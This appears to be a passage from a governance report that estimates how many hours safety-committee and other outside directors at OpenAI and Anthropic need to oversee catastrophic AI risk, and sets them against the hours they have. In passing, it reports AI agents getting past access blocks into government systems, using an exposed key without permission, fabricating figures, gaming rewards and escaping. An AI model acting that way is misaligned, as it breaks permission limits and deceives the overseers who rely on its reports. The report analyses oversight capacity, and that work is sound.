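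The next table adds the other steps and gives low, central and high figures for one serious incident. The reading figures are rounded from the lengths above, and all the others are assumptions.

| Hours per serious incident | Process oversight (low) | Informed challenge (central) | Independent review (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice and later updates | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Emergency meeting | 1 | 2 | 3 |
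| Reading | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Questioning management and outside investigators | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| First decision on what to pause, and on what terms to resume | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Later check of the repairs | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 15 | 36 |

At the informed challenge level, directors get updates in three half-hour calls and ask questions in two two-hour sessions, one with executives and one with the outside investigators. The decision row covers only the first days because the yearly count already includes later decisions to pause or restart training.

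The check of repairs is easy to forget because the incident is usually out of the news by then. In August, OpenAI described several of its fixes as tools it was still developing, including one to halt evaluations across the whole company. Directors can't confirm that such tools work until they are built, so the 2.5 hours allow for one hour about a month after the report and another 1.5 hours some months later.

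Some security staff would object to the emergency meeting because, for the first two days, the people who can answer directors' questions are also the ones trying to contain the damage, and a two-hour meeting would take them away from that work. A sensible chair would ask only what has stopped, who has been harmed and who may restart anything, and leave questions about blame for later. Even so, the court in the Boeing ruling faulted directors for accepting management's account after the first crash, so the hours directors spend after an incident have better legal support than most others in the time budget.

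The central figure could easily be too low. If the committee hired its own lawyers to investigate the executives, members might spend several more days on interviews and drafts. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and according to The Decoder, it wants outsiders to be able to search training data for similar behaviour. That would give directors better evidence but also more to read.

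### How many incidents a year

An incident is serious if it harmed or exposed people outside the company, or left a safeguard against catastrophic risk off for a long time. Serious incidents need their own review. A minor incident takes a paragraph in a regular update and a few questions.

OpenAI had at least two serious incidents in 2026 on this definition. The second is a group of intrusions into government systems. In one, which the AI Incident Database dates to 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service and wrote files to an internal server. No personal Medicare information is known to have been accessed, and OpenAI notified the Australian government. DT Next counts "a dozen or so" OpenAI incidents in all, some involving the websites of US agencies.

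The best guide to how often minor incidents happen is a list that OpenAI published in September. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it covered six cases from the previous six months, or 12 a year. In one, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission and then made up the figures it had failed to find.

Anthropic's two serious cases are the evaluation incidents, which one review could cover, and the filter gap. Its minor cases include a February incident in which it undid three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards, and one in April in which contractors at outside vendors used models beyond their assigned work. Mowshowitz's summary of the August Risk Report lists four more lapses, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Ten minor cases a year is a rough central estimate for a company with six on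 record by August.

| Incidents in a year (low / central / high) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 |
| Minor | 6 / 12 / 24 | 5 / 10 / 20 |

The low and high figures are assumptions. Incident counts depend heavily on what companies choose to look for and publish, so a company that reports more incidents may be more honest. OpenAI now promises to publish cases before it has fully fixed them, which should raise its count even if its models behave no worse. 2026 may also have been an unusually bad year, and better test environments may prevent many similar incidents.

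Assuming that a minor incident takes 0.1 hours at process oversight, half an hour at informed challenge and two hours at independent review, the yearly totals for I are:

| Incident hours in a year (low / central / high count) | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 / 9 / 18 | 18 / 36 / 72 | 48 / 96 / 192 |
| Anthropic | 5 / 9 / 18 | 18 / 35 / 70 | 46 / 92 / 184 |

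The director in the invented example at the start had ten hours for incidents. That is about right if she only checks procedure, but she would need more than thirty to provide informed challenge.

### Ten weeks from July to September

The calendar below shows one director's hours at informed challenge. It uses the earlier figures for releases, reports and training decisions, and spreads the work on each company's main incident over the weeks when that work probably took place.

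| Week beginning | OpenAI | Hours | Anthropic | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Breach traced and disclosed | 3.5 | Nothing counted | 0 |
| 27 July | New facts on 28 and 29 July | 0.5 | Three evaluation incidents disclosed | 3.5 |
| 3 August | Pause of some Astra work (week assumed) | 2.4 | UK institute's incident | 0.5 |
| 10 August | Wider training slowdown (week assumed) | 2.4 | Risk Report | 8.6 |
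| 17 August | Update on the investigation (assumed) | 0.5 | Nothing counted | 0 |
| 24 August | Both incident reports, restart of the largest training run, papers for Astra | 12.5 | Nothing counted | 0 |
| 31 August | Session with outside investigators, Astra release, report on automated research | 6.8 | Post on repairs, session with management | 2.5 |
| 7 September | Nothing counted | 0 | Nothing counted | 0 |
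| 14 September | Six minor incidents (week assumed) | 3.0 | Nothing counted | 0 |
| 21 September | First check of repairs, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (week assumed) | 3.4 | Nothing counted | 0 |
| Total | | 35.0 | | 15.1 |

The report on automated research is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how AI systems drive research inside the company. It counts here as a regular update.

Suppose the OpenAI director has another job and can find five hours a week, the rate assumed earlier for reading. Over ten weeks she has 50 hours for 35 hours of work, which is enough in total. But the week of 24 August takes 12.5 hours, more than a third of the work: four hours of reading about the incident, two hours with management, 2.4 on the restart and 4.1 on Astra's system card.

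Her backlog at the end of week w, S, follows from the hours that week needs, h, and the hours she has, a:

S(w) = max(0, S(w − 1) + h(w) − a)

If a is five hours, she is 7.5 hours behind on 30 August, 9.3 hours behind a week later, and still behind at the end of September. The yearly ratio of H to A hides this because it counts her spare hours in early August as time she could spend on a report that came out on the 26th.

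If she put off the work that didn't fit, she would finish it after OpenAI had resumed training and released its next model, too late to affect either decision. Both reports on why the last models had escaped, OpenAI's own and the one by METR and Redwood, came out on 26 August. OpenAI said that day that its largest training run was still on hold, and restarted it two days later. The next model, Astra, began to roll out on 3 September.

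Committee members may well have seen drafts before the public did. If the incident reports and the Astra papers had reached them a week early, the peak would have moved to the week of 17 August and fallen to 8.6 hours, which is still too many. METR's team only finished its last visit on 16 August, so a complete draft of the outside report was probably not ready much sooner.

The depth of oversight affects a director's workload even more in a single week than over a year. The week of 24 August would take about an hour and a half for process oversight and 30 hours for independent review. A director with a full-time job could not do the independent review without taking most of the week off.

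The calendar also leaves out minor releases and the time to bring in Paul Christiano, the committee's new member, in September. It doesn't include the intrusions into government systems either, which could add another 15 hours at OpenAI. The Anthropic column has no model releases because under the company's policy they don't go to the board. A major release would add 8.1 hours.

By these figures, Anthropic's directors had an easier time. Their busiest week, with the Risk Report, took 8.6 hours, but management had already made its decision and the next two weeks were clear. They still had 8.5 of the 15 hours on the evaluation incidents to do, because the full analysis and METR's review were yet to come. In August, nobody could tell them which week those would arrive.

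## The hours an outside director has available

American directors of listed companies report spending roughly 240 to 320 hours a year on one board. That time has to cover all of the board's work, so the hours a director has available for catastrophic risk (A in the formula) are only part of it.

### What directors report

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body, found in its 2025 survey of directors that independent directors' yearly commitment had grown from less than 250 hours to more than 300 over a decade (Sikora, 2025, *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*).

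Two surveys by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart give different averages for the time directors spend on board work. In 2024, American respondents reported an average of 242 hours a year at listed companies and 148 at private ones. The other survey, which is undated, found 321 hours at listed companies and 150 at private ones.

The undated survey is probably from 2023, because its results largely match the previous year's results that Spencer Stuart used for comparison in 2024. In both sets of results, for example, about a third of directors wanted to spend less time discussing activist investors.

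| Survey | Listed companies | Private companies | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD, 2025 | Over 300 h | Not given | Survey of directors |
| Spencer Stuart, 2024 | 242 h | 148 h | American respondents among 1,205 directors |
| Spencer Stuart, probably 2023 | 321 h | 150 h | 95 directors who answered a follow-up |
| Board Intelligence | 144 to 336 h, all companies | | 1.5 to 3.5 days a month, at an assumed eight hours a day |

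Both Spencer Stuart totals include meetings, preparation and travel. The 2024 total also includes contact with managers and other directors between meetings, so it should have been higher.

The average for listed companies fell by a quarter in about a year, even though 70% of the 2024 respondents said their hours had risen. The small follow-up survey is the most likely explanation for the drop. Its averages imply that only about 71 of the 95 directors sat on listed boards, and its questions were about each director's most complex board.

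All these figures are self-reported. Few directors keep timesheets, and they have some reason to look diligent. Those who respond may also be the ones who take the job most seriously. But three organisations using different questions got results in the same range, so the true average is unlikely to be 100 hours or 600. The time budget uses an assumed figure of 300 hours, which is near the upper end of the evidence.

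### Which developers are listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public in June. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, have been listed for years. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed.

The survey average for listed companies seems a better guide for both developers than the average for private companies, most of which are far smaller than OpenAI. OpenAI said in March that it was worth $852 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. If the private-company average did apply to OpenAI, its directors would each have about 150 hours for all their board work, half as much as Anthropic's.

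### A member of the safety committee

No survey covers safety committees, so this report uses the audit committee as a model. Its members, like those of a safety committee, read long technical documents all year and question management's account of them. In a survey probably from 2023, Spencer Stuart asked directors how many hours a month they spent on each committee, including meetings and preparation.

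| Hours a month on the audit committee | Listed companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 22% | 54% |
| 3–6 | 35% | 29% |
| 6–9 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 or more | 18% | 7% |

At listed companies, 43% of directors spent six or more hours a month on audit work, and 18% spent ten or more. Those thresholds equal 72 and 120 hours a year. This report uses their midpoint, 96 hours, as the central figure for a safety committee member, which is close to the 100 hours in the invented example at the start.

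The range describes busy audit committee members. If the answers are spread evenly within each band, the median director spends about 5.4 hours a month, or 65 a year. Members of a safety committee at a frontier AI developer probably have a workload closer to that of the busy members. Sikora reports that audit committees average four members, while Anthropic's safety committee has two, so each of its members has more to cover.

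But 96 hours may be too high. Listed companies must have an audit committee, and the law requires it to review accounts throughout the year, whereas a new safety committee could meet four times a year without anyone objecting. Anthropic's committee covers "risk" as well as safety, and "risk" may include subjects that have little to do with catastrophe. If those subjects took a quarter of the committee's time, the 96 hours would fall to 72.

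Committee members also attend the full board's discussions of catastrophic risk. The 96 hours exclude that time because a member would spend much of it hearing her own committee's report.

### A director outside the committee

For the other directors, the simplest assumption is that catastrophic risk is one of the 11 items on an average board agenda and that each item gets an equal share of the year's hours. A total of 300 hours would then give catastrophic risk about 27. The 2024 Spencer Stuart average would give it 22, and the higher average would give it 29.

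Nobody has measured this share, and the calculation is generous in counting all 300 hours, which include travel and, for most directors who are not on the safety committee, work on some other committee. Suppose a director makes eight trips a year of eight hours each and spends 65 hours on the audit committee. She then has 171 hours left for the full board's business, and an equal share of that is 16 hours.

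An equal share of the hours is probably too little for catastrophic risk, though. The 11 agenda items include approving the last meeting's minutes, and a board that took catastrophic risk seriously would spend more time on it than on the minutes. Two shares of the 171 hours would be 31 hours. The simple figure of 27 hours therefore corresponds to a board that gives catastrophic risk nearly twice as much time as an ordinary item.

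| Available hours in a year (A) | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee member | 72 | 96 | 120 | Busier audit committee members, with an assumed midpoint |
| Other outside director | 16 | 27 | 31 | Assumed share of the agenda |

### What else fills the year

Reading every ordinary board paper could take most of the 300 hours. Pantelides reports that the average board pack at companies with revenue above $600 million has 294 pages, up from 267 in 2023. With committee papers, directors of the largest companies get nearly 600 pages a month. At 30 pages an hour, reading them would take about 20 hours a month, or 240 a year.

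Board Intelligence's advisers find that directors spend three to four hours on each board pack, which is enough for 90 to 120 pages. A typical director of a large company therefore reads little more than a third of the main pack, and a system card sent in the same week adds to the reading they have to fit into those hours.

The next table shows how 300 hours might divide for a safety committee member who also sits on a second committee.

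| Work in a year | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Board meetings | 30 | Eight meetings of average length |
| Reading board packs | 28 | Eight packs at 3.5 hours each |
| Travel | 64 | Eight trips of eight hours (assumed) |
| Safety committee | 96 | Central figure above |
| Second committee | 54 | 4.5 hours a month (assumed) |
| Everything else | 28 | What remains |
| Total | 300 | |

The last row leaves about half an hour a week for calls with managers, talks with other directors and anything unexpected. Reading the eight board packs in full would take her another 50 hours. If she gave the company 242 hours in total, the average in the 2024 survey, she would run out of time before making any calls.

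Vas Narasimhan is in roughly this position. He runs Novartis, sits on Anthropic's safety committee and, according to Financial Express, chairs Anthropic's compensation committee. Because Novartis is a Swiss company, his travel could take much longer than the travel time in the table unless he joins some meetings by video.

Anthropic lists seven directors, while Sikora found that the boards of the largest listed companies average 12. Two of Anthropic's seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are executives, which leaves five outside directors to do most of the committee work.

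### Raising money and preparing to list

The surveys average over ordinary years, but 2026 was an unusual year for Anthropic's board. The company raised $65 billion, sent a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June and published the full prospectus on 26 October. It amended the prospectus a week later and set a price range on 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The evaluation incidents and the August Risk Report came during the same period.

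Anthropic's prospectus runs to 240,000 words over more than 300 pages, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney. At the central reading speed for system cards, a director would need almost 29 hours to read it once. That is slightly more time than a director outside the safety committee has for catastrophic risk in a whole year.

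Few directors would read every word of a prospectus, because lawyers and bankers check the text. But American securities law lets investors sue directors over a material misstatement in it, and a director's main defence is that she investigated with reasonable care. A prudent director might well therefore read the prospectus before a system card.

Some of this reading does help with safety. The filing's risk factors run to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and include harmful actions by the company's own models. A director who checked whether those warnings matched the latest Risk Report would be reviewing the filing and overseeing safety at the same time.

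The company's finances also affect what a safety decision costs. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. A director who had studied those commitments could better judge whether the company could afford to wait. Some of the hours directors spend on finance therefore help them oversee safety, though most probably don't.

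Some of the extra work ends with the listing, but a listed company must report its results every quarter and answer to many more investors. Anthropic's directors may find 2027 less frantic than 2026 but still not have many more free hours.

A member of OpenAI's safety committee who sits on both the company's board and the nonprofit's has to follow the company's fundraising and the nonprofit's affairs. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have no vote on the company's board, which should spare them some of that work. But Christiano, like Kolter, can observe that board, as Stokel-Walker noted in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), and an observer still needs to read the board papers.

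### How far the hours can stretch

A director can work more in a bad month. The five hours a week assumed for the summer's incidents would total 50 hours over ten weeks, just over half of a committee member's 96 hours. If she kept up that pace all year, it would total 260 hours, nearly all the time she gives the company.

How many more hours an outside director can give depends on her other work. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) reports that 59% of new independent directors at America's largest listed companies were retired. Anthropic's outside directors are busier. Besides Narasimhan, Jay Kreps was running the software company Confluent and Yasmin Razavi was working at the investment firm Spark Capital in May 2026 (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*). Anthropic said when Chris Liddell joined that he was also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Council on Foreign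 Relations.

Limits on outside directorships only weakly protect a director's time. Anderson and colleagues found that 86% of the largest listed companies restrict how many other boards a director may join, but most allow three or four other listed companies' boards. With four others, a director would sit on five boards, which at 242 hours each would take 1,210 hours, well over half of a full-time working year.

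Sikora warns that beyond some point, longer hours raise questions about whether a director is still independent. A director who spends half her week at the company and earns much of her income there starts to resemble an executive, and may find it harder to oppose the chief executive. Anthropic's new policy already offers each outside director $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, about a quarter more than the average at the largest listed companies.

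The concern that more hours would turn an outside director into management seems weak. Moving a committee member from 96 hours a year to 150 would add only about an hour a week. The reactor safety committee's members serve about 100 days a year and still give independent advice, although they work for a regulator and not for the company that wants approval.

Required filings may give better figures for particular directors. Listed American companies report each year how often their board and committees met, as Boeing does, so Anthropic's first annual proxy statement should show how often its safety committee met. American charities report each director's average weekly hours on their tax return, Form 990, so the return from OpenAI's nonprofit is another possible source. Those hours would be an estimate for all of a director's work, with no separate figure for safety.

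## The full estimate compared with the hours available

A member of Anthropic's safety committee needs about 146 hours a year to question management properly about catastrophic risk, and she has about 96. Checking procedure would take only 30 hours. Reaching her own conclusion about everything would take 408, more than most directors spend on all of a company's business.

### Every line of the formula

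The table uses the central counts for Anthropic and multiplies each by the hours per event, including both reading and meetings.

| Hours in a year | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning | 10.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Ceiling-raising releases | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | 4 × 8.1 = 32.4 | 4 × 20.2 = 80.8 |
| Minor releases | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 8 × 1.0 = 8.0 | 8 × 10.3 = 82.4 |
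| Risk Reports | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 8.6 = 25.8 | 3 × 16.3 = 48.9 |
| Framework revisions | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 5 × 1.4 = 7.0 | 5 × 4.1 = 20.5 |
| Regular updates | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 4 × 2.2 = 8.8 |
| Training decisions | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 2 × 2.4 = 4.8 | 2 × 7.2 = 14.4 |
| Serious incidents | 2 × 4 = 8.0 | 2 × 15 = 30.0 | 2 × 36 = 72.0 |
| Minor incidents | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 10 × 2 = 20.0 |
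| Total (H) | 30.0 | 146.2 | 407.8 |

The decimals let readers check the sums, but the totals are far less accurate than the decimals suggest. For informed challenge, about 97 of the 146 hours come from assumed durations, such as 75 minutes for a question session. The other 49 are reading time, calculated from measured document lengths, an assumed reading speed and assumptions about how much of the documents directors read.

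At informed challenge, major releases, learning, serious incidents and Risk Reports together take 118 hours, which is most of the work. Minor releases take only eight hours at that level. At independent review, minor releases take slightly more time than major releases, because the director no longer trusts management's label of a release as minor and reads eight more cards in full.

The invented example at the start came to only 60 hours for informed challenge, partly because it left out framework revisions, updates and training decisions.

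The yearly count assumed 12 releases. The independent list *Anthropic models* and Anthropic's own pages together show 13 in 2026 by 9 November, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos models once. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on that date. Five of the 13 seem to have been more capable than any earlier Anthropic model: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, and the three Fable and Mythos pairs.

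That is one more major release than the table includes, which would add 8.1 hours at informed challenge. But Anthropic had published only two full Risk Reports, in February and August. That is one fewer than the table includes, which would subtract 8.6 hours. The two differences almost cancel out, so the table keeps the original counts.

Opus 5.5 is a borderline major release. On its Transparency Hub, a site that summarises its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) calls the model its most capable general release to date, but says it does not raise alignment risk and crosses no higher threshold. Counting it as a major release would add another seven hours.

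### What changes with OpenAI's record

OpenAI's central counts give 28 hours for process oversight, 124 for informed challenge and 372 for independent review. The changes at informed challenge are:

| Difference from Anthropic | Hours |
|---|---|
| No Risk Reports | −25.8 |
| Three fewer framework revisions | −4.2 |
| Three more training decisions | +7.2 |
| Two more minor incidents | +1.0 |
| Net change | −21.8 |

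OpenAI's advantage comes entirely from the missing Risk Reports, and may not be real. If OpenAI's committee gets a similar review of all the company's models three times a year, its members need 150 hours, slightly more than Anthropic's. If it gets nothing like a Risk Report, its members spend 26 fewer hours a year but have to work out the overall risk themselves.

The range of decisions the committee has the right to approve matters about as much. If the committee reviewed only ceiling-raising releases and left training decisions to management, each member would need 104 hours for informed challenge.

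### Reading everything once

A quick check on the estimate is to ignore meetings and count only the words. At the central counts, a year of Anthropic's documents looks like this:

| Documents | Number × length | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Cards for ceiling-raising releases | 4 × 69,000 | 276,000 |
| Cards for minor releases | 8 × 53,000 | 424,000 |
| Risk Reports | 3 × 53,000 | 159,000 |
| Framework texts | 5 × 9,500 | 47,500 |
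| Total | | 906,500 |

Reading all of that takes 63 hours at 238 words a minute, 108 hours at the central speed of 140, and 151 hours at 100. Using the 13 actual releases and two Risk Reports brings the total to about 922,000 words, which hardly changes the hours. The figure for minor releases may be a little high, since the contents list of Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.6 ends at page 133 and the cards used for the average are much longer.

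A committee member reading at the central speed would use up her 96 hours for the year before she finished the published documents, leaving no time to ask anyone questions. A fast reader would finish with 33 hours left for briefings, deliberation, learning and incidents.

### Which combinations fit

The ratios of H to A below use the central values for available hours, which are 96 for a committee member and 27 for any other outside director. The ratios in brackets use the high and low ends of the available hours.

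| H divided by A | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, committee member | 0.31 (0.25–0.42) | 1.52 (1.22–2.03) | 4.25 (3.40–5.66) |
| OpenAI, committee member | 0.30 (0.24–0.39) | 1.30 (1.04–1.73) | 3.88 (3.10–5.17) |
| Anthropic, other director | 1.11 (0.97–1.88) | 5.4 (4.7–9.1) | 15 (13–25) |
| OpenAI, other director | 1.05 (0.92–1.78) | 4.6 (4.0–7.8) | 14 (12–23) |

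A committee member can do process oversight at either company in less than half of her available hours. She can't do informed challenge across the whole workload in a year like 2026, though at OpenAI she comes close if she has 120 hours. She doesn't have enough hours for independent review of everything.

For a director outside the committee, the hours needed for process oversight are too close to the hours available to tell whether she has enough time. She may not need to repeat the committee's checks, because Delaware law lets her rely on its report. But she cannot provide informed challenge, because the learning it requires would take 30 hours and she has only 27 in total.

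Oversight would take up a larger share of OpenAI directors' time if they work the shorter hours that directors of private companies report. If a committee member there had 48 hours, half the central figure, process oversight would still fit easily, but informed challenge would need 2.6 times the hours she has.

Two more surveys suggest that the estimate of available hours is about right. Most respondents in Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment* put one directorship at 20 to 40 days a year, or 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day. Corporate Board Member's *How Directors Are Driving 2025 Growth* reports a survey by the accounting firm BDO, in which directors on well-functioning boards spent an average of 285 hours a year on their most challenging board. They spent about 30% of that time, or 85 hours, reviewing materials and researching issues. Informed challenge would take 49 hours of reading on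 catastrophic risk, more than half the time these directors spent on reading and research for all subjects.

Working 146 hours a year would take a committee member just over 12 hours a month, and some directors already work at about this rate. According to Spencer Stuart, 18% of audit committee members at listed companies spend ten hours or more a month on committee work, compared with only 10% on compensation committees and 6% on nominating committees.

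### Which assumptions matter most

The total ranges from 30 to 408 hours depending on the depth of oversight, and no other choice or assumption changes it nearly as much. The next table keeps the depth at informed challenge, uses Anthropic's record, and varies one input at a time. The ranges for releases, incidents and reading speed come from the earlier estimates. The other ranges are assumptions, running from half the central value to double, except that the share of a document a director reads is capped at 100%.

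| Input | Range | Total hours | Difference | Total with this input at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing, questions and deliberation | Half to double | 126–187 | 60 | 106 |
| Incidents | 1 serious and 5 minor, to 4 and 20 | 129–181 | 52 | 111 |
| Share of each document read | Half to double | 126–173 | 47 | 105 |
| Fixed learning | Half to double | 131–176 | 45 | 116 |
| Releases | 6 to 18 | 126–166 | 40 | 106 |
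| Reading speed | 238 to 100 words a minute | 126–166 | 40 | 97 (no reading time) |

The total stays above 96 hours even if any single input is set to zero (last column). A director who could absorb every document instantly would still need 97 hours. If Anthropic released no models, the committee's other work would take 106 hours. The shortage of hours at the informed challenge level therefore doesn't depend on any single guess, although several guesses could be wrong at once.

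The order of the rows is less reliable, because it depends on how wide each range is. For example, if the range for releases ran to 24 instead of 18, it would add as much as doubling deliberation does. The range for reading speed may also need to include slower speeds. Board Intelligence's *In the boardroom size matters* gives 30 pages an hour as the maximum for a reader who already knows the content. The central speed is close to that maximum, and few directors know the content of a new system card, so it is more likely to be too fast than too slow.

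The inputs also tend to move together. In a quiet year, with the low count of every event and incident, an Anthropic committee member would need 91 hours for informed challenge and would just about have them. In a busy year she would need 218 hours. The figures for OpenAI are 75 and 189. A board that set its directors' hours to match a quiet year would have less than half the hours it needed in a busy one.

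Process oversight takes 44 hours in a busy year, which fits within the hours available. Independent review exceeds them even in a quiet year, when it takes 237 hours. These two conclusions are much more certain than the one on informed challenge.

The following table gives the point at which each verdict for Anthropic reverses. "Work" here means everything except fixed learning.

| Director and depth | Verdict | Change in work that reverses it | Available hours that reverse it |
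|---|---|---|---|
| Committee member, process oversight | Fits | More than 4.3 times as much | Below 30 |
| Committee member, informed challenge | Does not fit | 43% less | 146 |
| Committee member, independent review | Does not fit | 90% less | 408 |
| Other director, process oversight | Narrowly does not fit | 15% less | 30 |
| Other director, informed challenge | Does not fit | None, because learning takes too long | 146 |
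| Other director, independent review | Does not fit | None, because learning takes too long | 408 |

At OpenAI, the conclusion that directors lack time for informed challenge is easier to reverse. A 30% cut in the work would reverse it, as would a year without a serious incident, which would lower the total work to 94 hours. Faster reading alone would reverse it only at about 900 words a minute.

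### If releases or documents double

Either could happen fairly soon. Eight of Anthropic's 13 releases came in the five months from 9 June to 9 November, a pace of 17 to 19 a year. That is already close to the high case of 18, which takes 166 hours at the level of informed challenge. The company's Risk Reports grew by almost 80% in six months, whereas Board Intelligence found that the average board pack grew by 27% between 2019 and 2025.

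| Hours for an Anthropic committee member (and ratio to 96) | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 30 (0.31) | 146 (1.52) | 408 (4.25) |
| Releases double to 24 | 35 (0.37) | 187 (1.94) | 571 (5.95) |
| Every document doubles in length | 34 (0.36) | 195 (2.03) | 543 (5.65) |
| Both | 41 (0.43) | 257 (2.67) | 789 (8.22) |

The hours needed for process oversight stay almost the same, because the director reads summaries and asks the same few questions each time. With both changes, independent review would take about 800 hours a year, which is what members of the US reactor safety committee give.

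The figures for longer documents assume that the director keeps reading the same share of each one. She might instead keep reading the same number of pages, which would cover a quarter of each major card rather than half. Her hours would not change, so a record of them would not show that her oversight had become shallower.

Reports under the White House Accord will add some work from 2027. Two reports a year would take less than two hours in total if each is as short as a regular update, or 17 hours if each is as long as a Risk Report.

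### Earlier estimates

There seems to be no earlier published estimate of the hours directors need to oversee catastrophic risk at an AI developer. The closest comparison is for ordinary boards. Based on figures from Pantelides and an eight-hour day, reading all the monthly papers at the largest companies would take 0.7 to 1.7 times the hours directors say they work.

Anthropic's committee would need 108 hours to read the published documents and has 96 available, a ratio of 1.1, which falls inside that range. This supports the estimate only mildly, because both calculations use a similar reading speed. It does suggest that directors of large companies normally receive more than they can read, whether or not the company develops AI, though what they might miss is different at an AI developer.

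The estimate for informed challenge includes 40 hours for everything after the reading, apart from incidents. By comparison, Boeing's safety committee is assumed to spend 32 hours a year in meetings. For a company that releases about one model a month, 40 hours doesn't look excessive.

### Board papers may be nothing like the published documents

Management could well send directors something much shorter than a system card. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports that half of organisations had heard from directors in the past two years that their meeting materials were too long.

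The average committee pack in 2025 had 88 pages, according to Board Intelligence. If a safety committee met five times a year, as the average committee does, and got packs of that length, each member would have 440 pages to read, which would take about 15 hours. Replacing the 41 hours of event reading with those 15 hours lowers the estimate for informed challenge from 146 hours to 120. That is the top of the range for available hours, so only a member who gives the most time in that range would have enough.

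Directors might also read more than the estimate allows for. If unpublished passages and internal reports made the reading for major releases and Risk Reports 50% longer, the total would rise to 162 hours. Directors would also be reading drafts, which may change. Anthropic made small corrections to the Opus 4.6 card even after publishing it, on 6, 10 and 17 February.

On balance, this objection probably lowers the estimate, because busy executives and directors both like short papers. But shorter papers leave more to explain in the briefing, so directors would spend some of the saved reading time asking questions.

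### Experienced directors read selectively

A good director knows which claims in a card tend to be weak and goes straight to them instead of reading from front to back. People who read these documents for a living are also selective. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a card with more than 200 pages, mainly covers what had changed, because the cards now come out so often.

The estimate for informed challenge already assumes that a director reads selectively. If she could do as well with half as much reading, the total would fall to 126 hours.

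Short texts can also inform a director if she picks the right ones. The executive summary of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card describes the model as far from able to substitute for the company's research staff, but gives no score in that passage. The Transparency Hub adds that the model scored 55.8% on an internal test made from real engineering problems, where the company thinks a substitute would reach 85%. A director could read both paragraphs in two minutes and would then know to ask why the company chose 85% rather than 60%.

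Experience should shorten the meetings as well. A very capable director who needed only half the assumed time for every event and incident, plus the usual 30 hours for learning, would finish in 88 hours, so informed challenge would fit within the hours available. This is the best argument against the verdict, and it may be right on some subjects for a member like Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, who can skip most of the technical teaching.

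It is harder to believe of directors in general. In Board Intelligence's *Effective board reporting*, 63% of respondents were not confident that people fully read the board pack before meetings. Some of the unread material was surely not worth reading, but we can't tell from directors' hours whether they skipped a section because they judged it unimportant or because they ran out of time.

### Hours do not measure understanding, candour or independence

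This objection is correct, and it mostly leaves the number alone. It changes what a ratio below 1 is worth.

Britain's Post Office, for example, spent two decades falsely prosecuting people who ran its branches, based on data from a faulty computer system called Horizon. Pantelides says one reason was that the board lacked the technical literacy to challenge what it heard about the system. A former chair, Alice Perkins, told the public inquiry that she didn't have the same instincts on IT as on subjects she knew. Time spent learning how such systems fail might have helped her more than another fifty hours reading papers from the same managers.

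Directors who understand less than the estimate assumes will need more time to learn. Doubling the fixed learning hours for informed challenge raises the total to 176 hours. Even that may not be enough, since some people will never be comfortable with the material.

More reading time won't help directors discover a failed test that management has left out of the papers. In Pantelides' figures, 42% of directors thought management was not upfront enough about bad news in its briefing notes. The six hours a year for talking to safety staff may therefore be worth more than their small share of the total suggests.

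Directors can become less independent even when their recorded hours look sufficient. *Board Oversight of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) warns that directors may defer too much to a colleague designated as the AI expert and lose the incentive to learn the subject themselves. Each member of a five-person committee could then record 146 hours while only one of them ever challenged anything.

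In Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024), 74% of American respondents said they had enough time in board meetings to cover the relevant topics, so directors might consider concerns about time overdone. But 41% also named AI as a subject that needed more discussion, and these were mostly people at companies that use AI rather than build it.

The ratio of hours needed to hours available is most useful when it exceeds 1, as it does for informed challenge. The directors must then be leaving out some of the work, and it is fair to ask them which parts. A company that reported its directors' hours as proof of good oversight would be misusing the figure.

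## Ways to reduce the hours each director needs

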